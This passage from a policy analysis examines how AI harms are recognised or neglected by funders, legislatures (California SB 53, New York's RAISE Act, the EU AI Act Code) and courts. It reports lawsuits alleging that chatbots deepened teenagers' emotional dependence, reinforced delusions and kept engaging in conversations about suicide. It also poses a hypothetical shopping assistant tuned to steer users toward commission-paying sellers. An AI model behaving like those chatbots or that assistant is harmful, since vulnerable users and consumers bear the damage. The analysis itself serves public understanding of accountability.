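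The percentages depend heavily on the search words. For medicine these were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search would miss a paper about patients or diagnosis that used none of them. Both percentages are shares of all generative AI research, most of which is not about harm. The true shares are probably higher, but the search would have to have missed a great many papers for 4% to become a major research effort.

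Strauss and colleagues searched for eight areas, including hallucinations, copyright and advertising, but not unemployment, electricity use or the loss of professional skill. Even a study of gaps in research needs a list of places to look, and this one came largely from lawsuits and from risks that AI companies had already named. The study's funders included Omidyar Network, one of the ten foundations in Humanity AI. That does not make the counts wrong, but it means that funders on both sides have paid for accounts of what matters.

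Sociologists of science use the term "undone science" for research that nobody funds or finishes but that social movements or civil society groups often think is worth doing. On this view, the gaps come from a contest between groups over what researchers should study. The idea fits chatbot addiction, since families and campaigners have been asking for answers, but it fits the radiologists less well. Their patients have no way to notice a gradual decline in skill and so no reason to organise, and a research gap is harder to recognise when nobody has complained about it.

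Sympathetic funders don't always fill the gap either. In September 2026 Humanity AI opened a $10 million call for work led by affected communities in education, labour and the economy, and the arts. The illustrators closely fit the third area. But Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) excludes projects that are primarily research unless they advance community leadership and action. An economist who only wanted to find out how much income the illustrators had lost therefore couldn't get a grant, although the illustrators could get one to campaign for better terms.

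The OpenAI Foundation's funding is less closely related to research on harm. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits to explore how AI could help with community services, arts and local journalism. That is more than six times the value of Humanity AI's first pooled grants.

### Whether neglectedness leads funders to unowned harms

Coefficient Giving chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. These criteria should, on the face of it, lead it to look for harms without an institutional owner, which are neglected by definition.

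People who use the three criteria often write them as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Suppose, using invented figures, that the world spends $1 million a year on addressing doctors' loss of skill and $200 million a year on addressing AI-enabled catastrophes. Another $1 million would double spending on the first problem but increase spending on the second by only 0.5%, so the first scores 200 times higher on neglectedness.

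Suppose that loss of skill among doctors will kill 50,000 people over ten years, and that there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion. The expected deaths from catastrophe are 10 million, or 200 times as many. If the two problems are equally tractable, and catastrophe already receives 200 times as much funding, the result is a tie. A funder who puts the chance at 2%, or who also counts the future generations that an extinction would prevent, will fund work on the catastrophe. One who puts the chance at 0.1% will strongly prefer to fund work on doctors' loss of skill.

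So neglectedness can count heavily in a harm's favor and still be outweighed by other factors. Karnofsky was open about this, writing that the funder worked "in an expected-value framework" and was interested in unlikely events with very large effects.

A harm can lack an institutional owner without being neglected, because neglectedness measures how much money and attention a problem gets, which is only part of ownership. Economists have written about automation for decades, but nobody has had a duty to the illustrators it affects. Karnofsky judged economic disruption "somewhat less neglected" than misuse and accidents, which was reasonable in 2016.

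Tractability counts against harms that no institution owns, because a foundation can pay for data but cannot make anyone act on them. If it funded a careful study showing that radiologists had lost skill, a medical board could still do nothing. The lack of an owner therefore makes a harm both more neglected and less tractable.

The history of AI safety shows that this need not be decisive. In 2016 no government institute tested AI models for catastrophic risks, and few funders cared about them. Karnofsky called tractability "my biggest reservation" and feared that the work could be futile. The answer was to support people and organisations for years, on the theory that a field would be able to act when the time came. By the four-part test, catastrophic AI risk then had hardly any owner, and a funder looking for neglected problems found it, so the neglectedness argument has succeeded at least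 once. Funders could have been as patient with gradual harms, but they weren't, mainly because of the weight they gave to extreme outcomes.

Karnofsky's further reason, the weakest, was that economic harm would probably develop gradually, "with opportunities to respond as it develops". That is true when some institution is watching the harm and has to deal with it. Without such an institution, people have more time to respond, but nobody in particular is responsible for doing so. Karnofsky added that the ranking could easily change as the organisation learned more.

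In 2026 Coefficient Giving offered $10 million to $30 million for work on AI's effects on health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries (Arizona State University, *Funding Opportunity*, 2026). Technion's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice of the same call, lists helping emerging economies withstand disruption to their labour markets as an example. This is close to a harm that Karnofsky had placed under "other risks" ten years earlier. That harm has partly returned, but as a global health concern, and the governance call of the same period still required work to be relevant to catastrophe.

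A researcher who wanted to test American radiologists without their software would be a weak candidate for both of these calls, and reviewers for Humanity AI's open call would probably consider the project research only. A British team might have had a better chance of getting one of the systemic safety grants, if it could do the work for £200,000.

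## Harm categories set by legislators and regulators

Unlike a foundation, which can only pay people to study a harm, a legislature can require a company to prevent or report it. But legislators seldom design a new agency to enforce such requirements. Most regulators that deal with AI have responsibilities set by older laws on unsafe products, misleading sales, personal data, discrimination or national security. A new harm usually goes first to whichever agency already handles something similar.

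### Agencies older than AI

Suppose an employer uses an AI program to screen job applications. An equality regulator can act if the program rejects women more often than equally qualified men, and a data protection authority can act if it leaks applicants' CVs. If the vendor lied about the program's accuracy, the agency that polices false advertising might investigate. But no agency has a reason to investigate if the company's recruiters gradually lose the ability to judge applications themselves.

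Some older regulators have broad mandates. The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, accepted in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness that a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury. But it still has to show that a company's practice was unfair or deceptive.

When legislators write a law specifically for advanced AI, they still have to choose an agency to run it. The July 2025 draft of California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, would have required companies to report dangerous incidents to the Attorney General. The enacted law sends the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. New York gave nearly the same job to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. An emergency office is well suited to receiving reports of sudden disasters,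 but its staff have little reason to look for damage that accumulates over ten years.

Laws about catastrophe are also unusual. Most American state AI laws and bills focus on matters such as bias and discrimination, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' briefing *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. SB 53 and its New York counterpart matter here because they cover the most capable models and define in detail which harms count.

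### California's definition of a catastrophic risk

SB 53 covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. All developers of these models must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

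These duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, gives it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Either result has to arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

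- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It also does not count a fall in the value of shares as lost property. This is reasonable, since otherwise the release of a good new model that reduced a competitor's market value by a billion dollars might count as a catastrophe.

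### A $2 billion loss, $20 at a time

Suppose 100 million people use a shopping assistant built on a frontier model. The assistant's maker has tuned it to favour sellers who pay commission, and over a year each user spends $20 more than they would have with honest advice. The total loss is $2 billion, twice California's threshold.

The amount of money probably isn't what keeps the law from covering this harm. The law defines property as "tangible or intangible", so a lawyer could argue that the users' money qualifies, although overpaying for a kettle would be an unusual form of property loss. The exclusions don't clearly apply either.

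The "single incident" clause is a much bigger problem, because the loss comes from perhaps a billion separate recommendations over twelve months. SB 53 does not define "incident", so someone could argue that releasing the assistant was the incident and that every purchase followed from it, but that would be a very strained reading.

The example does not match any of the listed conduct. The assistant has not attacked a computer or helped anyone make a weapon. Steering someone towards a worse deal is not theft unless it involves something like a deliberate lie. The assistant did not act without human oversight, because the developer's staff chose the tuning and could watch the results. It has not evaded the developer's control, because it is doing what the developer wanted.

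The July 2025 draft was worded differently. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month, gives the threshold as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The damage could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability, such as theft by deception with limited human intervention.

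This wording would have removed the doubt about money and most of the difficulty over a single incident. It would not have caught the shopping assistant, because the draft also required something like a crime. If an AI agent acting without oversight tricked each of the 100 million people out of $20 over a year, the draft would have covered it as a scheme, but under the enacted law the developer's lawyers could argue that there were 100 million small thefts and no single incident.

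The draft's reporting duty was also broader than the enacted law's. Loss of control over a model would have been a critical safety incident if it caused anyone financial loss or property damage, however small. Under the enacted law, it must cause death or bodily injury.

According to the same committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the bill's supporters narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the exclusion for share values and refined definitions. The analysis does not specifically mention the removal of "scheme, or course of conduct". One change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for deaths and serious injuries from 100 to 50.

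The law was narrowed even though other harms were known. The September analysis lists labour market disruption, market concentration and environmental damage among the risks of frontier models. It places bias, environmental impacts and lost jobs among the risks that have already had real effects, and describes loss of human control and widespread harm by malicious actors as "less-established". The law's definition of catastrophe mostly covers the less-established group. California dealt with some of the other harms separately, for example in a 2025 law on companion chatbots, but SB 53 does not require plans to mention them.

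### New York's adoption of the California text

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (RAISE Act; New York State Senate, 2025), in June 2025. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property. The harm did not have to come from a single incident. It did have to come from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The bill covered many more crimes than California's list, and the year of $20 frauds would probably have counted as critical harm.

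The bill also barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. At most, California's law penalizes a developer for failing to publish, report or follow its own plan.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls the governor's proposal "a complete rewrite" but adds that legislative leaders managed to strengthen it. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that it would be amended, and signed the amendment in March 2026.

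The amended definition, in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), is almost word for word California's, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, however. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the June bill. The new office is in a department that deals with people's money, but developers have to report a huge financial loss to it only if the loss meets a definition written with weapons, crimes and models that escape control in mind.

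### Systemic risk and serious incidents in EU law

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can be due to the models' reach, or to actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning from the model to the many products that other companies build on it.

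Most of this definition fits the shopping assistant, if its users were Europeans who lost €20 each. A €2 billion loss affecting 100 million people could well count as a significant impact due to reach, and the definition doesn't require a single incident or a crime. But its opening phrase limits it to risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A much older model could recommend an overpriced kettle, so the risk may not be specific to the advanced ones.

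A diffuse harm often comes from many people using ordinary AI abilities. The clause excludes such harms on one reading, but not if an advanced model's enormous reach counts as part of what makes the risk specific to it. The radiologists' loss of skill is even further from the clause's scope, because software that only reads scans is not a general-purpose model.

The definition of a serious incident, described earlier, covers serious harm to property but leaves unclear whether 100 million losses of €20 count as one serious harm or as 100 million trivial ones. It also requires an incident or malfunction, but the assistant is working as designed. The clause on fundamental rights is wider than anything in SB 53, but it would help only if a lawyer could find a rule that the assistant's maker had broken.

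### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements another way.

In the final safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, specify four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess:

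- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, required companies to assess a fifth risk, "large-scale, illegal discrimination", such as a model passing its bias on to many hiring or lending products built on it. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of optional risks.

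According to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the drafters accepted that the optional risks were serious but left them optional because they thought them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. This comes close to disowning in Gusfield's sense, although the drafters were able to name the laws they had in mind.

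CDT finds gaps in each of the EU laws it reviews. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished systems, but a company that builds a hiring product may be unable to fix a bias in the underlying model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act includes no assessment of fundamental rights. How data protection law applies to AI models was still under discussion at the time of CDT's review.

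Moving a risk to the optional list also had practical consequences, because the third draft required companies to set a level of unacceptable risk for each mandatory category and required outside assessors to examine only the risks that the company had identified. CDT also disputes the technical premise, citing research that found larger models could become more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English even as they understood the dialect better. This suggests that some discrimination grows with capability.

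The drafters' position became harder to defend in July 2026, when the EU amended the Act to postpone its duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit. These duties are a large part of the "other parts of the AI Act" the drafters relied on. Older discrimination and data protection law still applies, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same amendment gives companies a firmer legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. But a model developer could reasonably have expected someone downstream to be checking for bias under the AI Act by now, and for many systems that duty has not begun.

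### The criteria behind the Code's list

The second draft lists the criteria used to choose the mandatory risks. Some come from the Act, while others concern whether a risk can materialise quickly, set off further harms, become irreversible, or let a small group cause a large effect. A biological attack meets all four of these. Radiologists' loss of skill may be hard to reverse, but it is slow and does not depend on a small group of attackers.

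The drafters also used practical criteria, under which a risk should appear in major international frameworks, a model developer should be able to assess it, and existing work should show that at least some aspects of it can be assessed. These are reasonable conditions for a legal duty, since a company cannot run a required test that nobody knows how to design. They also give funders of early research some influence over later law. Philanthropic money helped create the hacking and biology tests described in the previous section, and those fields had established methods by the time the drafters were looking for risks that met this condition.

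The final Code treats speed as a contributing characteristic, not an essential one. A slow harm can therefore qualify if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, significant for the EU market and able to spread at scale.

### The duty to look for other risks

Measure 2.1 is the part of the Code (Samwald et al.) most useful for harms with no owner. It requires each signatory to list other risks, besides the four specified ones, that could be systemic, analyse them, and decide which ones its model poses. The company must consider information from monitoring after release, serious incidents and near misses, along with relevant information from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

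The Code's starting list includes risks to public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security and democratic processes, as well as risks from concentrated power. The chatbot suicide, the data centres' water use and the illustrators' lost income all fall under these headings. The Code is an operational list that includes many of the harms in the academic taxonomies, at least as topics to consider.

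Once a company identifies a risk as systemic, it has to write scenarios for it, gather evidence, run evaluations, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. But the company itself first decides whether a risk such as emotional dependence is specific to high-impact capabilities, and it has a financial reason to decide that it isn't. It could list economic security, write a paragraph on why older models pose the same problem, and do none of the further work.

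The AI Office can push back by giving signatories evidence of a neglected harm, which they must then consider. Under the Code's preamble, signatories are also to consider current rates of adoption when they identify risks, which helps them identify harms that grow as more people use a product. Whether the clause catches anything outside the four specified risks depends on how sceptically the Office reads the companies' explanations.

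### The rules in force in December 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act is law but does not apply until 1 January 2027. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aiming to override state AI laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

In Europe, the amending law, often called the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply from August 2028. ComplexDiscovery notes that the AI Office's full enforcement role still began on 2 August 2026, so the Office can now enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Two new prohibitions began to apply on 2 December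 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

| Text | Scale of harm | Single incident needed? | Limit on the cause | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Over 100 people, or over $1 billion in money or property | No, a scheme also counts | Listed dangerous capabilities | Superseded |
| SB 53 as enacted | Over 50 people, or over $1 billion in property | Yes | Listed conduct | In force |
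| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in money or property | No | Weapons, or a wide range of crimes | Replaced |
| RAISE Act as amended | As in SB 53 | Yes | As in SB 53 | Applies from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | "Significant impact" on the EU market | No | Specific to high-impact capabilities | In force |

### Lists that change with governments

A government can also change its categories without passing a law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework sorts harms into those affecting people, organisations and ecosystems, and mentions natural resources and the environment. A July 2024 supplement on generative AI listed twelve risks, including environmental impacts, harmful bias, and people's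 overreliance on AI systems or emotional entanglement with them. NIST had therefore listed several slow or diffuse harms under the previous administration.

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so these deletions would not themselves remove any legal duty, but laws sometimes refer to the guidance. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, counts substantial compliance with the latest version of NIST's generative AI supplement towards a company's defence. If NIST removed a harm from the supplement, a company in Texas could ignore that harm without weakening its defence.

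Two government institutes that test AI models changed their names in 2025. In February, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with instructions to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

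A new name is weak evidence that the work has changed. The British institute has since published research on people's emotional use of chatbots, and its grants for systemic safety began before it was renamed. Still, weapons and cyberattacks have stayed on the list through each of these changes, and they also appear in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code. Whether bias and environmental damage were listed has depended much more on who was in office. An institution is more likely to keep responsibility for a harm that both main parties regard as a security matter than for one that voters associate with a single party.

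### The case for narrow definitions

The most practical argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one may never become law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, in 2024 and signed the less demanding and much narrower SB 53 a year later. New York's governor accepted the RAISE Act only after legislators replaced much of it. Supporters of SB 53 or the RAISE Act could fairly prefer a law that covers a few catastrophes to a vetoed bill that covers every harm in the taxonomies.

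Legal certainty is another reason. A developer can work out whether its model helps people make nerve agents, but it cannot easily tell how much of a fall in illustrators' incomes is due to its own product rather than a competitor's or a recession. A duty to report "harm to society" would encourage some companies to report nothing and others to send the regulator more than it could review. Regulators also need limits because a small office that has to monitor every kind of harm may not examine any of them properly.

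These arguments are strongest when a law punishes people for causing harm. SB 53 mostly requires companies to plan, publish and report, and its maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. A wider definition would mean more assessments and paperwork, but the law would not make the developer pay for the illustrators' losses. Certainty therefore seems a weaker reason for a narrow definition here than in a criminal statute.

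The desire for certainty does not explain every cut, either. "Scheme" and "course of conduct" are familiar terms in American law, and the July draft that used them kept the billion-dollar threshold and the list of dangerous capabilities. Restoring the two terms would extend the definition to a year of small automated frauds without making developers responsible for harms across the whole economy. The definition would still not cover the lawful shopping assistant, which is better suited to consumer protection law, or the radiologists.

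Critics objected to the EU's list for different reasons. BEUC's *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice*, from the European consumers' organisation, argued that the draft's shortcomings would harm consumers and asked for changes to its risk taxonomy. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary from a company that hosts openly available models, criticised the same draft for enshrining two of "the most problematic categories of systemic risk" and raised concerns about the effect on smaller developers. Complying with each category on a mandatory list costs money, and small companies have fewer staff to do the work.

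Legislators can start with a narrow definition and widen it as evidence accumulates, but only if someone has the job of proposing the change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three definitions in SB 53, but these determine which models and developers the law covers, not which harms count. New York's new office can recommend any change to the RAISE Act in its annual reports, which begin in January 2028.

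## Harm categories set by lawsuits and insurers

People can sue over a new kind of harm before anyone has added it to a list, because negligence law covers careless conduct in general. But courts rule only on cases brought to them, so the harms they recognise depend on who sues and what the law lets them sue for.

### From an experience to a claim

Most injuries never lead to a lawsuit. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path from injury to dispute into three steps. People first realise that an experience has injured them (naming), then hold someone else at fault (blaming), then ask whoever they blame for a remedy (claiming). The claim becomes a dispute if it is refused.

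Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation, for example, took it for granted for years that they would have trouble breathing after a decade in the job. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they came to see this as a problem. They could then blame an employer or a manufacturer for it and make a claim.

Most cases drop out early in this sequence, according to Felstiner and colleagues. The radiologists' patients cannot notice the decline in skill, and the shopper doesn't know about overpaying by $20, so none of them can name a harm. The illustrators can name their loss but may struggle to blame anyone for it. Felstiner and colleagues distinguish a grievance from a complaint against nobody in particular, such as one about the weather or inflation, and a slow fall in commissions can seem to be nobody's fault. By contrast, parents whose child has died know at once what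 they have lost, and the conversations on the child's phone may suggest whom to blame.

The sequence simplifies how disputes develop. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that use or cite the original framework, calls it linear and stresses the influence of institutions, politics and the people around the injured party. The early steps still matter for policy. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that cheaper access to courts would mostly help people who had already recognised their injuries. Free lawyers would therefore not help the radiologist's patient, who has not recognised the injury, but regularly testing radiologists might.

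### What the courts filter out

People who do make a claim must meet several legal requirements. The first is standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff in a US federal court needs a real injury that is traceable to the defendant's conduct and that a judgment could redress, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court applied this test to 8,185 people whom a credit agency had wrongly flagged as potential terrorists or drug traffickers. The agency had given third parties misleading reports on only 1,853 of them, according to Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*. The Court held, five to four, that the other 6,332 could not claim damages for the inaccurate files. They had faced a risk of harm, but Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2021) summarises the ruling as requiring more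 than a risk "that never materializes".

This rule excludes harms that have not yet hurt an identifiable person. If a radiologist has become less skilled but has not missed anything on a patient's scan, the patient has no claim for damages in federal court. The shoppers would meet the rule, because losing even $20 is a concrete injury. Someone who faces an imminent risk can still ask a federal court for an order to prevent it. State courts, where families have brought most of their suits against OpenAI, set their own rules on standing.

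Lawsuits also leave out harms whose cause is hard to prove, because the plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct caused the injury, and usually that the defendant could have foreseen it. OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). An illustrator suing over lost income would have to show how much of the loss was due to one company's image generator. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) adds the case of an open model that thousands of developers copy and modify, so that no single organisation maintains every version.

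Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES sue its makers for damages in proportion to their market shares, since nobody could tell which company had made which pill. The ruling solved the problem of identifying the company, in a case where there was already good evidence that the drug caused the cancers. Under a similar rule, the illustrators would still have to prove that generated images caused their loss.

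A third requirement applies to people who have lost only money. In most negligence cases, American courts compensate financial loss only if it follows from an injury to the plaintiff's body or property. When a gas leak emptied a Los Angeles neighbourhood, local businesses lost their customers and sued the gas company. California's Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019 because the leak had not damaged their property. Judges fear that without this rule, one careless act could create liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", as Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1931. Slow, diffuse harms come close to fitting that description. The rule has exceptions for fraud, contracts and rights created by statute, so the shoppers would do better under a consumer protection statute than in negligence.

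Finally, the court must be able to offer a useful remedy. Few people would sue on their own over $20. A class action can combine 100 million small claims, but many companies' terms of service require customers to go to arbitration one at a time. Money also can't restore a radiologist's lost skill, although a court could in principle order training. Even when money would help, the defendant may be unable to pay. Character.AI, a chatbot company that several families have sued, entered bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company and makes the people suing it wait alongside its other creditors.

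### What copyright holders won

Authors passed all these tests because copyright is a property right that Congress created. Copying an author's book is a recognised injury, and American law sets damages of at least $750 for each registered work, so the author doesn't have to prove how many sales they lost to the copying.

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, meaning copying that needs no permission, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

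The settlement paid for piracy, not lost work. It covered only books that met conditions such as timely registration with the US Copyright Office, which is why the number of books is so much smaller than the number of downloads. An author whose income had collapsed received the same amount per book as one whose sales had risen. An illustrator who had lost half her commissions to generated pictures received nothing unless she had rights in one of the covered books.

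Judges disagree about the illustrators' actual complaint, that AI floods the market with competing work. Alsup compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to competing books. Two days later another California judge, Vince Chhabria, rejected that comparison in a case against Meta. He thought "market dilution" would often make training on copyrighted work unlawful, but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. If appeals courts adopt Chhabria's view, part of the illustrators' loss could become a legal harm, at least for those whose pictures a company copied. An illustrator whose work wasn't used for training could lose the same income and have no claim.

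The law is still unsettled. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected ROSS Intelligence's fair use defence for copying Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool, but The Rio Times notes that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). Another group of writers must sue Anthropic, Apple, Google, Perplexity, Nvidia and xAI separately, as Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reports, which makes each claim more expensive to pursue.

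### Families with transcripts

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after long, intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024.

The company argued that its chatbot was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. It also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case continue. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the judge treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the output was protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle suits over teenagers' mental health, and AI Productivity points out that a settlement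 sets no precedent. No jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations had become but did not end them, according to Fortune (2025).

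OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It said that a full reading of the chats showed the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", and pointed to suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it (filing quoted in Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). Both sides rely on the same transcripts, which can show what the chatbot wrote and when, but not what Adam would have done without it. Juries regularly decide such questions in ordinary negligence cases, but the illustrators have no comparable record to show a jury.

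In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines'. The lawyers' motion discussed eight of them, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or worsened their mental health, so harms of this kind can reach court even when no one has died. A separate federal suit is going ahead after a judge refused in April to pause it, the Daily Journal (2026) reports. Four more people's cases arrived in San Francisco in October. The families were still waiting for an answer on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026).

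### How the chatbot harm gained owners

In the two years after Garcia sued, companies and governments took on duties that they had not had before.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o names emotional reliance as a subject for further study |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI |
| May 2025 | New York enacts a law on AI companions |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI, which outlines new safeguards the same day |
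| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots; OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts its companion chatbot law; OpenAI adds emotional reliance to its standard tests; Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |

The events in this table are not necessarily causes and effects. The same-day safeguards look like a response to the Raines' suit, and Pinkston (2026) writes that the timing of a later one, a "trusted contact" whom ChatGPT can notify, "isn't coincidental". But OpenAI had written about emotional reliance before either family sued. In early August 2025, three weeks before the Raines' suit, it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It already tested models for replies about suicide and self-harm, and in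 October it added tests for emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies.

Pressure from the press and government officials was also growing. In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that had allowed romantic chatbot conversations with children, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies soon afterwards. When Character.AI restricted its younger users, it cited news reports and questions from regulators.

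The parents who sued are the clearest link between the lawsuits and the new duties. Garcia campaigned for California's bill, and she and Matthew Raine testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The suits gave them evidence and public attention, but bereaved parents can testify without suing. The record supports, at most, the conclusion that the lawsuits probably sped up changes that had several causes.

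The new ownership also covers only part of the harm. California's law requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for suicidal users, and lets injured users sue. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports won't show how many people have stopped seeing friends. OpenAI's tests score a model's replies in difficult conversations, but finding out what months of use do to a person requires a trial that follows users over time. Suicide after long chatbot use now scores higher on the four-part test, but the score for dependence that never leads to a crisis has risen much less.

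### States as plaintiffs

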